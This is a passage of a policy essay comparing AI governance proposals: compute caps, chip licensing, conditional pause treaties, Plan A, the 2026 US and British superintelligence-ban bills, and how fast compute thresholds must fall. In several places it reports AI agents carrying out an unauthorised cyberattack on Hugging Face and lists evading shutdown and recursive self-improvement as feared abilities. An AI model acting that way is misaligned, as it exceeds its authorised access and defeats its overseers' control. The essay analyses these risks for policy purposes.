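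Counting all the computing behind each output could also close a gap in ControlAI's and MIRI's plans, which let several developers train the same weights in turn. Developers would begin with quarterly estimates of this total, and each output would eventually carry a cryptographic record of it.

For a person who has downloaded an open model, the speed cap changes almost nothing. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a model with 30 billion active parameters needs roughly 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token. At the cap, it could produce

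10²⁰ ÷ (6 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 1.7 × 10⁹ tokens per second,

which is more than a billion words. A thousand copies, each writing 100 tokens a second, would use 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, less than a hundredth of the speed at which reporting begins. A criminal group could run a large hacking operation on that scale. The cap would matter only to a company or government that filled a giant data centre with copies of an open model and had them work together, for example on AI research.

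### Chips that need permission

Aguirre would enforce the caps partly through the chips, which would need regular permission to keep working, as with the offline licences that Al Ramiah and colleagues describe. Whoever grants that permission, by default the company that sold the chip, could turn a model off by withholding it. The chips could also require signatures from several parties, so that governments shared control.

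Other controls would limit the size of clusters by restricting which chips can connect to each other, or check a chip's location by timing its replies. A signal travels at most 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that returns a signed message within two milliseconds is no more than 300 kilometres from the sender.

These controls suit closed models, which run in a few known data centres. An open model can move to any chip with enough memory, including older chips and consumer graphics cards that can run without permission. Even on controlled chips, it would be hard to block one particular model. To protect privacy, Keep the Future Human suggests limiting oversight to measurements of how the chips are working, with no direct access to data or models. An authority that couldn't see which model a chip was running could ration the chip's work, but it would have to weaken that privacy protection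 to block only a dangerous open model.

### Liability, licences and open weights

Below the caps, the plan relies on liability and licences. Aguirre thinks the most dangerous systems are those that combine high capability, generality and autonomy. Their developers and hosts would face strict liability, under which a victim doesn't have to prove fault, and some individuals could face criminal liability. A developer who showed that a system lacks one of the three properties would face ordinary liability instead. A self-driving car, for instance, is autonomous but narrow. End users would be exempt, though someone who runs a downloaded model at home is arguably both a user and a host.

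Licences would take longer to set up. The requirements would range from notifying the regulator about the weakest models to giving quantitative safety guarantees before training the strongest.

Open models would get no exemption from the safety criteria. Regulators would assume that people will remove any safeguard they can, so they would judge an open model by what it can do without those safeguards. This rule is clearer than anything in ControlAI's or PauseAI's plans, and it would probably prevent the release of most open models in the higher tiers. Regulators would also assume that closed weights will spread unless their security is very strong. That partly answers the complaint that licensing favours closed companies, because a company with poor security would face much the same test as an open developer.

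Aguirre would also support ControlAI's *A Narrow Path*, but thinks it needs even more political will and coordination than his own plan.

### A pause that depends on official testers

The Existential Risk Observatory's Conditional AI Safety Treaty would let frontier development continue unless official testers object. Scholefield and colleagues give the decision to AI safety institutes such as Britain's AISI. It would work roughly as follows:

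1. The institutes set a compute threshold and decide how to count FLOP. The proposal gives no figure, and the institutes could add other measures.
2. Cloud providers identify their customers and report how much compute they use.
3. Institutes or other public bodies test each model above the threshold during its development. They get more access than an ordinary user, which could include the weights and the ability to fine-tune the model.
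4. The institutes may also ask for a safety case, a structured argument that the risk stays below a set level. American nuclear regulators, for comparison, aim for less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of reactor core damage per year.
5. If the institutes find an unacceptable risk, governments must make sure that the model's development pauses.

The risk could come from misuse, loss of control or another malfunction. Ideally, the rules would apply to military as well as civilian models, and an international research laboratory would get no exemption, unlike MAGIC in Miotti and Wasil's plan.

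The proposal is unclear about what happens when an institute is unsure whether a model's risk is acceptable. The institutes should be "convinced" that it is, which puts the burden of proof on the developer, but the pause begins only if they "determine" that it is not. Because no test can certify that a model is safe, many cases would meet neither standard. A cautious institute could then pause work on the model, while one under pressure to help its country's leading company could let the work continue.

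Security rules may prevent institutes from closely examining foreign models, so each would have to accept the others' results. American officials would probably judge American models and Chinese officials Chinese ones. MIRI's draft instead requires inspectors from both countries to approve every run in its middle band. The pause would apply only to the model that failed, so a rival using similar methods could continue until its own model failed.

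The treaty has no rule on published weights. Testing during development could reveal a danger before anyone outside the company had a copy, and testers able to fine-tune a model could also check how easily its safeguards can be removed. If the danger is discovered only after release, a pause would stop the developer's further work, but people could keep using the published copies and post-training them below the threshold. The treaty would also require audits of developers' information security, which would help protect weights from theft but wouldn't stop a developer from publishing them.

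### The treaty letter and its shared laboratory

An open letter calling for an international AI treaty makes four main proposals: worldwide limits on training compute that would fall over time, a commission to check compliance, a joint safety laboratory modelled on the European physics centre CERN, and access to safe models through APIs. The proposals give no figure for the compute limits.

None of the four covers the publication of weights, but the one on APIs suggests that countries could instead use capable models on someone else's servers, which would give them less reason to race to build their own. They would still depend on whoever ran the servers, which supporters of open weights want to avoid.

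Tolga Bilge, a co-author of *A Narrow Path*, has proposed a similar treaty that does include figures. According to Scholefield and colleagues, only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could develop models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The laboratory could train a model like gpt-oss-120b, and GPT-4 would be just under its limit. Unlike CERN, which shares its results widely, the laboratory would have to keep its weights private, or the limits on everyone else would lose much of their purpose.

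Duncan Cass-Beggs and others propose a similar structure but define its levels by risk instead of FLOP. A joint laboratory would develop models above a "tolerable" level of risk, and development above an "unacceptable" level would stop until adequate controls existed. This avoids choosing a FLOP threshold in advance, but somebody would have to judge the risk of every model.

### Plan A: public research and private weights

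In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, a scenario about how the United States and China could manage AI together. The group presents the scenario, called Plan A, as a recommendation, not a prediction. In Plan A, the two governments take joint control of AI chips and stop large-scale AI research for about six months in 2029. They then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities, and pause again in the mid-2030s when AI roughly matches the best human experts. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

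Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of Plan A but is not a listed co-author, says it has an explicit rule on open weights. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, he writes that the two countries would stop big companies from training new open-weight models after 2030, but nobody would search for existing ones. Either government could eventually halt the chips in licensed data centres.

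A supplement, the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, would keep frontier weights inside secure data centres and let inference centres run only approved models. Existing open models would presumably need approval to run there, though people could still use them at home. To prevent leaks, data could leave the research centres at only about 1 megabyte per second. At that rate, copying out the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI published in a compressed format of about 65 gigabytes, would take 18 hours. Frontier models of the 2030s would probably be much larger, but this limit alone wouldn't protect smaller ones.

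Nearly all research would be public, including algorithms and code. Outsiders could then check companies' safety arguments, and companies would have less reason to race for discoveries they couldn't keep to themselves. Any company with enough compute could build a comparable model, so public methods would replace open weights as a protection against concentrated power. The supplement estimates, very roughly, that 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would leak to outsiders, compared with 14 per cent under the strictest secrecy. It accepts the greater leakage because it considers poor regulation a bigger concern than secret projects.

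This is risky because existing open models would remain. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, one commenter objected that people could use newly published methods to make those models dangerously capable. Another reported that one of the plan's authors had agreed on a podcast that any slowdown in algorithmic progress must come mainly from regulation, not transparency. If regulators allowed a powerful new post-training method, anyone with an old open model and enough uncontrolled chips could use it.

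Alexander also worries that a government might adopt the ban on open weights, which concentrates power, without the duty to publish research, which spreads it. He suggests that the ban may make little difference in the end, because if a leading model costs $10 billion to train in 2030, few companies will want to give it away.

Plan A is motivated by the same fear of uncontrolled superintelligence as MIRI's proposal, but it argues against stopping AI development for decades. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives three main reasons. The agreement might collapse, as arms control treaties have. A country might secretly keep about 1.5 per cent of the existing chips and use them to get ahead. And dangerous training might eventually need only the kind of hardware that universities own. Plan A would therefore use the pause to have confined, roughly human-level AIs work on alignment,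 whereas MIRI would not allow anyone to train those AIs.

The disagreement is a matter of degree. The plan's supplement includes an option to ban AI research that needs a lot of compute, which is similar to MIRI's proposal. In the online discussion, one of the authors wrote that a long shutdown "might even be better than Plan A".

### When people notice the danger late

Suppose a new method uses only 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model that can carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. Its developer publishes the weights in March, and nobody notices the ability until June.

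Aguirre's caps would allow the run, which uses a two-hundredth of the total limit and is too small to require a report. Only the tests for a licence might reveal the danger. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, the institutes would never have examined the model if they had set the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. With a threshold of 10²⁴, they would have examined it but might have missed the ability. The treaty therefore shares the main weakness of a fixed cap, which is that the number may be too high, and it also depends on good tests.

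A fixed cap doesn't depend on anyone recognising the danger. MIRI's limit would have stopped this run even if the model had looked harmless, though it would also stop many harmless runs. A conditional pause interferes less with safe models, but it requires the institutes to find the problem and governments to act on it quickly.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's plan gives a hypothetical example of how slow this could be. An Indian company publishes a paper about a technique that makes its model slightly smarter. By the time American officials have made any progress with the Indian regulator, companies elsewhere have probably copied it. A month later, a report links the technique to signs of scheming, and the officials need another month to reach the president. Such delays are common in government, and training can be much faster. A hundred thousand H100s can perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about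 24 days, so a developer could start and finish a run of that size between two monthly tests.

Scholefield and colleagues think people may react only after AI has caused harm, and they want companies to report such incidents. A report about a closed model could lead to its withdrawal, but by the time an open model caused an incident, it would be too late to withdraw it. It may therefore make sense for governments to allow closed models up to a fairly high compute cap and pause them when tests find a problem, but to set a much lower fixed limit for models whose weights developers want to publish.

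## The 2026 bills to ban superintelligence in the United States and Britain

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would immediately pause work on the largest American models, without waiting for testers to find a danger. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced it on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and require federal approval for other very large models. The British bill, which Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the same month, contains a ban but no approval system.

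The sponsors of the American bill announced it on 3 September but did not introduce it that day, though some reports, such as MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, give that as the bill's date. The press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, calls it "forthcoming legislation", and on 16 September WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) still listed it among bills not yet formally introduced. The sponsors' releases give no bill numbers, but Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* gives S. 5493 for the Senate version and H.R. 10538 for the House version.

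### Two definitions in three weeks

The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence between announcing the bill and introducing it. The earlier wording is in Sanders and Casar's summary, and the later wording is in their second press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted in *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. In both versions, a system counts as superintelligence if it meets either the intelligence test or the power test.

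| | 3 September | 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of domains or tasks | Exceeds humans across most domains |
| Power | Can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | Can destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |
| Models that fall just short | Covered if someone can easily modify them to meet the test of intelligence | Not mentioned |

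The earlier wording would have banned AI that matched people at many tasks, which is roughly what most researchers mean by AGI. The later wording would let a company build such a system if it got federal approval and the system had none of the other forbidden abilities.

"Most" is easier to apply than "a broad range", because a regulator can count domains. But someone still has to choose which domains to count and which humans to compare the model with. If a model beats the average adult in fourteen of twenty domains but the best specialist in only three, whether it is superintelligent depends on which of the two the regulator uses for comparison, and neither release specifies which.

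The loss of the words about modification matters most for open weights. With those words, a developer couldn't defend a release on the grounds that the model was slightly below the line when published, if anyone with a modest budget could raise it above the line by post-training. Without them, the person who did the post-training would break the ban, but the developer who supplied the weights might not. *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026) summarises the definition in the bill's text and doesn't mention modification either.

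### Abilities that fall short of superintelligence

The bill also covers some systems that are much weaker than superintelligence. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, a report from a Hong Kong news site, lists the abilities that the bill treats as precursors:

- evading shutdown commands;
- carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks;
- making it easier to design nuclear, biological or chemical weapons;
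- recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system makes itself more capable and then uses the gain to improve itself further.

Casar said the bill would "immediately halt" such abilities, and his examples included AI that develops new AI in place of people.

This part could be the first to have an effect. No system has been shown to exceed people in most domains, but OpenAI's agents already carried out an unauthorised cyberattack when they broke into Hugging Face in July. None of the published accounts attaches a compute threshold to the list, so it might also apply to a small open model.

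How many models the bill would cover depends on what "unauthorised" means. If it covers only systems that attack without being told to, few current models would qualify, and mostly by accident. If it covers any system that can carry out an attack when a criminal asks, it would probably include GLM-5.2, which refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks CAISI gave it. This broader reading might also make much useful security software illegal.

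### The pause and the charters

The pause would apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, according to the sponsors' section-by-section summary as Stan reports it. ControlAI and PauseAI chose the same threshold. Training gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 took an estimated total of between about 4 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for each model, so developers could have trained all three during the pause, unless the models had one of the listed abilities.

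A new Department of Artificial Intelligence, with a secretary in the cabinet and a board of scientific advisers, would end the pause once it was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The president would nominate the secretary, which would give him a good deal of control over how long the pause lasts. Donald Trump has called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". If he refused to staff the department, the pause would continue. He could also fill it quickly with people who shared his view, and they could write rules that allowed nearly everything.

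After the pause, a company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter, a licence for the company itself. Each advanced model would also need approval before deployment. The department would monitor these models throughout their development for warning signs such as an ability to change their own functions. It could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Such an order works well when the only copy is in the company's data centre.

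Violations could bring up to 20 years in prison for company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals, and a ten-year ban from the industry for other employees. Companies could be forced to dissolve and lose their assets.

The pause's effect on large models that companies already sell is less clear. Tom's Guide expects the bill wouldn't automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. But companies keep post-training their models after release, and if that counts as development, they would have to leave any model above the threshold as it is.

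### Uploading, hosting and downloading weights

Accounts of the bill differ on which acts it forbids, and its effect on open weights depends almost entirely on those acts. For superintelligence itself, the sponsors' summaries list developing and deploying. Tom's Guide adds acquiring and distributing. HK01 lists developing, deploying, possessing and funding, and applies the list to systems with the precursor abilities as well.

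On an ordinary reading, uploading weights or hosting the file counts as distributing them, and downloading them counts as acquiring them. The longer lists would therefore cover uploaders, hosting sites and downloaders. A ban on possession would go further, since it could apply to a person who lawfully downloaded a model and kept the file after the department decided that the model had a forbidden ability. Such a ban would resemble Miotti's 2023 treaty and have the same problem with private copies on portable drives. The penalties mention unaffiliated individuals, which suggests that the sponsors also had people outside companies in mind.

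The reported rules are narrower for models above 10²⁵ operations that are not otherwise illegal. Tom's Guide says companies would need authorisation to develop or distribute them, whereas Stan describes a charter for companies that build or sell them. The difference affects open models because their developers give the weights away. If the bill regulates distribution, an American laboratory would need permission to publish the weights of such a model, and Hugging Face might need it to host them. If the bill covers only building and selling, the laboratory would still need a charter because it built the model, but a site that hosted the weights for free might not.

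This difference is largest for foreign models. An American department has no power over a Chinese developer, so it could easily reach only the American site that hosts the files. A rule on distribution could remove a large Chinese model from the main download site, though Americans could still get it from a server abroad. None of these accounts mentions a permit for downloading or running an otherwise legal large model, so a person who found one elsewhere could presumably use it.

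The sponsors' one-page summary contains no exemption for existing models, small models or research. Small models fall outside the pause and the authorisation rules only because they are below the threshold.

### The British bill

*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) connects both bills to growing fears that powerful systems will escape human control. The two bills would work very differently. ControlAI drafted the British one, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill.

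| | American bill | British bill |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Exceeds humans in most domains, or can destroy or disempower humanity | Can seriously damage national security by overpowering or evading the state |
| Weaker systems | Ban on systems with listed abilities | Limits on work that improves four precursor skills |
| Large training runs | Pause from 10²⁵ operations, then authorisation | No threshold or licence, but compulsory precautions |
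| Publishing weights | Authorisation for large models, if the bill covers distribution | No specific rule, though an emergency direction might forbid it |
| Who enforces it | New federal department | Home Secretary |

A system that did nearly all office work better than people but couldn't defeat an army or a police force would be illegal under the American definition and legal under the British one. A system that was mediocre at most things but could hack past the intelligence services and cripple the state would probably count as superintelligence in Britain. The American bill would cover it only if it met the test of power or fell under the list of precursors.

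The British bill restricts distribution less than the American one. Someone in London would not need permission before uploading a large model's weights, and would not break any rule by downloading a Chinese model. The American bill seems to give officials a chance to stop a release in advance, which is necessary to control open weights, at least for models above the threshold.

### Who wrote and endorsed them

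ControlAI wrote the text of the British bill and briefed the politicians who now support it. There is no comparable evidence of its involvement in the American bill, and neither of the sponsors' releases credits an advocacy group with drafting or endorsing it. A photograph in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) shows Sanders speaking on 15 September at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference on AI legislation in Washington, but this does not show that an advocacy group had a part in the bill.

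The capability test in the American definition resembles MIRI's draft agreement, which defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The idea may have been borrowed, or the drafters may have shared the same concern independently. The shared threshold of 10²⁵ operations is even weaker evidence of borrowing, because the EU uses it too. ControlAI also has its own draft for Congress, which Miotti says would let AI development for defence and business continue. A pause on every model above 10²⁵ operations fits badly with that promise.

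The named supporters are mostly individuals. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes two current employees of AI companies. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thinks the result could be very good or disastrous, and that nobody should take the gamble. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, said the present course will most likely end in an existential catastrophe. Their support shows that some employees of AI companies want a ban, but not how many.

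Sanders and Casar also present the bill as a way to hold AI companies to their own promises. OpenAI and Meta had said they would halt development of a system they couldn't operate safely, and Anthropic made a similar promise to pause in 2023. The sponsors point out that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. That is a good argument for outside supervision but a weaker one for a permanent ban, since those agents were not superintelligent.

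### Objections and answers

Neither part of the American definition comes with a test for whether a system meets it. Nobody can try out a model's ability to destroy humanity, and testers can learn little from exams in separate subjects about what a system could do by combining its skills over several months. The lack of a test matters more in a law with prison terms, because American courts can strike down a criminal statute that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. The sponsors leave the judgement to the department and its scientific advisers. That might work for shutdown commands and cyberattacks, which testers can simulate, so in practice enforcement would probably depend mostly on the list of precursors, as it would in Britain.

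The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a Washington think tank, objects that the country would lose the benefits of more capable AI. Its president, Daniel Castro, expects such AI to speed up medicine and science, raise productivity and lower costs for families. He was responding on 3 September to the earlier, wider definition. The objection is still strong against the pause, which would stop the next generation of ordinary commercial models for an unknown time. It is weaker against the permanent ban, because a system can find new drugs without outperforming people at most other tasks.

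The pause wouldn't depend on any treaty, so American companies would stop while Chinese ones continued. MIRI's researchers estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. In an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar says the United States should respond by pursuing international agreements, as it did during the Cold War. The bill would make this official policy, along with export controls and coordination with allies.

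The Cold War is a mixed precedent for this. The main nuclear treaties between the superpowers limited weapons that both already had. Biological weapons are a closer match, because the United States ended its offensive programme in 1969, before the convention banning such weapons opened for signature in 1972. The Soviet Union signed too, but secretly kept a large programme. An American pause might persuade China that Washington was serious, or remove China's reason to bargain. Export controls would help while Chinese companies needed foreign chips, but they would not stop those companies from publishing model weights.

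Other members of Congress have proposed less drastic measures. The Frontier Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, would require audits of AI developers and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". An official would license the auditors, not the models. The Stop Rogue AI Act, announced on 9 September by a Democrat and a Republican, would have a federal standards institute develop ways to identify and control AI agents. These bills would interfere much less with ordinary development, but they would depend on somebody recognising a danger in time, which is unreliable when a model's weights are about to be public.

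### After the November elections

The American bill had poor prospects when its sponsors introduced it. Republicans controlled Congress, and the House had been due to leave Washington after the week of 14 September and return only after the midterms. On 3 November the Democrats won both chambers. The next day Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the bill's original House backers, called on her party to make a pause on advanced AI a priority for the first day of the new Congress. She also asked it to regulate the industry and ban superintelligence.

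Both versions were still in committee after the election. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will expire, and Sanders and Casar will have to introduce it again. Democratic committee chairs could then give it a hearing, but passing it would be harder. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of both chambers. The bill also comes from the party's progressive wing, and other prominent Democrats, including Governor Wes Moore of Maryland, have proposed their own plans.

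Local votes on data centres in November are weak evidence of national support for banning superintelligence. According to Landes, about 33 of roughly 45 measures passed with restrictions, but voters were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure.

The government has already rejected the British bill. Introducing a bill in the Commons is a formality, as MPs first debate and vote on it at its second reading. A backbencher's bill seldom becomes law unless the government gives it parliamentary time. Burnham had not adopted Sobel's bill by the end of November.

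## Lowering the thresholds as training becomes cheaper

A limit in FLOP reflects what a training run of that size can produce when governments set the limit, but better algorithms and data let the same compute produce more capable models over time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the compute behind the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, while efficiency has improved two- to sixfold a year. A cap on compute stops the growth in compute but not the gains in efficiency, so a developer who stays within the limit can still train a better model every year.

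### How quickly a fixed limit loosens

Let T₀ be the limit today and g the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. To allow the same capability and no more, the limit after t years must be

T(t) = T₀ / g^t.

The same rule gives the time until a capability that takes T₀ today needs only a smaller amount, T:

t = log(T₀/T) / log g.

MIRI's draft bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP and leaves runs below 10²² FLOP unmonitored, so T₀/T is 100. If the compute needed to match a given model falls by a factor of g = 3 each year, then after about 4.2 years anyone could match today's 10²⁴ FLOP model in an unmonitored run. That would take 2.6 years if g is 6, and 1.1 years if g is 60.

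The table adds two budgets that an individual might have. It uses MIRI's figure for the speed of an H100, and the home computer is hypothetical.

| Yearly gain (g) | Years until 10²² FLOP is enough | Years until one H100 can do it in 30 days | Years until a home computer a tenth as fast can do it in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
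| 20 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 60 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

Errors in g, the yearly gain in training efficiency, compound. If a regulator divides the limit by 3 every year while the true gain is 6-fold, the limit will be 16 times too high after four years. If it divides the limit by 10 while the true gain is 3-fold, the limit will be more than 120 times too low after the same four years.

### Why the estimates of g differ

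The usual starting point is *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which Ho, Besiroglu and others published in 2024. They began with a standard formula for how well a model predicts text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average prediction error, N its number of parameters and D its number of training tokens. E is the error that no amount of training removes, and the other letters are constants. The researchers replaced N and D with "effective" amounts that grow exponentially with the calendar year, as if better methods made each parameter and token count for more. Using data from 2012 to 2023, they found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8.4 months. Kembery gives the 95 per cent interval as 5.3 to 13 months, which corresponds to a g between 1.9 and 4.8. The central estimate of g is usually rounded to 3, the figure MIRI uses in its draft.

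This method assumes that all developers have equally good techniques at any one time, which is clearly false. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by one of the researchers behind the estimate, acknowledges that this could be a serious flaw. It also reports a much wider interval, 1.5 to 64 times a year, based on updated data.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate better methods from larger training runs. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, C, for each of 179 models, and related it to training compute, F:

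C = k log F + b

Here k measures how much a model gains from extra compute if its developer changes nothing else, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. The researchers estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation differ in size but share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives

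g = e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

The result depends heavily on the Llama generation used. The first two give 5 and 4, but Llama 3.1 gives 20. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it. Across all three generations, the plausible range is 1 to 50.

The highest estimate comes from MIRI's own *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. For each level on a public index of model capability, it fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The median line gives a g of 16, and an average weighted towards the lines the author trusts gives about 60. For the following year the author expects about 20, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and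 200.

Trend lines fitted to so few models can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, training would become more than 200 million times as efficient in a year. One commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* also considers the estimate too high, because developers tune newer models more closely to benchmarks and many of these models have been trained to reason at length before answering. The author replies that reasoning training is a real algorithmic advance. That seems fair, though part of the gain comes from spending more compute on each answer.

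The studies also measure different things. The 2024 estimate covers only the first large training run and stops in 2023, before reasoning models. Ho and colleagues exclude models that learned from larger ones, while MIRI's estimate includes post-training and covers only the most efficient models. MIRI's estimate is the most relevant for setting a limit, because a regulator needs to know how little compute a careless developer would need to repeat what a careful one has done.

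Other recent figures fall between these. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources that put g at about 3 or 4, but one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and another is based on falling prices. The Epoch AI essay gives a guess of 10, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. The 3 in MIRI's draft is therefore probably too low to plan with. If MIRI's later expectation of 20 is right, a 10²⁴ FLOP run one year after the draft could produce a model that would have needed 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly GPT-4's training compute, when the draft was written.

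A single value of g may also not suit training runs of every size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares transformers with the older networks they replaced. By Epoch AI's account of the experiments, transformers were 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, the gain exceeds 20,000 times. If that is right, progress helps large runs much more than small ones, so a limit of 10²² FLOP could be lowered more slowly than one of 10²⁴. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the largest figure depends on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude.

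### Who may lower the limit

| Plan | Who can lower the limit | How soon | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft, ordinary change | The technical body | No set timetable | Veto by the United States or China |
| MIRI's draft, urgent change | The Director-General | Immediately, for 30 days | Both countries must approve an extension |
| Miotti's 2023 treaty | A yearly conference, and later an agency | At least once a year | No voting rule |
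| Open letter for an AI treaty | Not specified | "Over time" | Not specified |
| PauseAI | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

Scher and colleagues allow an urgent change only if inaction would pose a security risk. Such a change can lower the FLOP limits, reduce the permitted size of an unmonitored cluster or widen the limits on research. Urgent changes are hardly needed to keep up with ordinary progress, because the limit has to fall by only about 9 per cent a month if g is 3, and 22 per cent if g is 20. They are more useful after a sudden discovery. If someone found a way to train models with a tenth of the compute, the Director-General could cut the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP the same day. But if China or the United States then withheld approval, the limit would return to 10²⁴ after a month.

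The team presents the need for consensus as protection against pressure to relax the rules. Requiring consensus does prevent a formal relaxation, but leaving the limit unchanged also relaxes the rules, by a factor of g each year. A better default might be a limit that falls on a modest schedule unless both countries agree to hold it, so that either country's veto would keep the rules tight.

MIRI's draft also reduces the need to lower the thresholds for monitored runs, because those runs may use only methods on an approved list. A declared run of 10²³ FLOP, for example, can't benefit from a new technique until the technical body approves it. For honest developers, the list keeps g close to 1. The limits that most need to fall are therefore 10²² FLOP and sixteen chips, because nobody checks the methods used below them.

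Miotti's treaty requires countries to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the higher of its two compute limits, above which AI is banned. The treaty says that dangerous systems will need less compute over time, partly because of new ways of prompting existing models. But just before each meeting, the limit could be 3, 6 or 60 times too high. The agency meant to adjust both limits would not exist at first, because the treaty only commits countries to negotiate its creation. In the meantime, any country may set stricter rules at home.

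*A Narrow Path* depends less on lowering thresholds. Its bans on AI that improves AI, can escape or has unpredictable abilities apply however much compute was used to train a model, so only its licensing threshold becomes less effective as training becomes cheaper. The benchmarks in ControlAI's later brief might also cover models that need less compute to train.

The open letter calls for a procedure to lower its limits as algorithms improve, but leaves the procedure to the negotiators. One proposal on LessWrong is more specific. The limits would rise slightly every day on a published schedule, to avoid a sudden jump at the end of a pause, but a neutral international board of experts could quickly vote to lower them if a discovery made training cheaper.

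PauseAI has no procedure for lowering its 10²⁵ FLOP limit. It relies on its test of expected capabilities, which doesn't loosen as training becomes cheaper, and on its long-term limits on publishing methods and improving hardware.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers only training, but a model can also improve when it uses more compute to answer each question. The technical body MIRI proposes would watch for new prompting methods that make an old model perform much better. If it found one, lowering the training limit would not affect the models people already had.

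Distillation causes a different problem. When a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger "teacher" model, the official count for the small model leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities and took 3 per cent of the compute. If a developer could copy GPT-4 at the same ratio, the copy would take about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below the threshold for MIRI's ban. Large language models may not compress so well, and distillation mostly spreads capabilities that already exist. But MIRI's draft leaves existing models in use, so developers would still have many teachers to copy.

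The LessWrong proposal would count the compute behind both the weights a developer starts from and any model that supplied training data. Data that provably existed before September 2021 would be exempt. This would close the gap if developers knew where their data came from, but those who collect text from the web often can't tell whether a model wrote it, or which one.

Efficiency gains from post-training are the least understood. Epoch AI cites estimates that individual post-training techniques typically improve efficiency by 5 to 30 times, but companies publish too little about their post-training compute to show how fast such gains accumulate. MIRI's separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training would also have to fall, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how fast.

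Training across scattered machines makes any limit harder to enforce, though it does not change how much compute a capability needs. A thousand home computers, each a tenth as fast as an H100, could together perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about four months if they lost no time communicating, though real networks would lose a lot. Still, lowering the permitted cluster size helps less if the people breaking the limit never put their machines in one place.

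### When the limit reaches home computers

Cheaper chips bring this point closer. Kembery cites an estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that the cost of training a model to a given capability falls by a factor of about 1,000 in five years. At that rate, by 2029 it would cost about as much as a family car to match the best models of 2024. The estimate implies a factor of about 4 a year, close to the result of combining a g of 3 with chips whose performance per dollar doubles every two and a half years.

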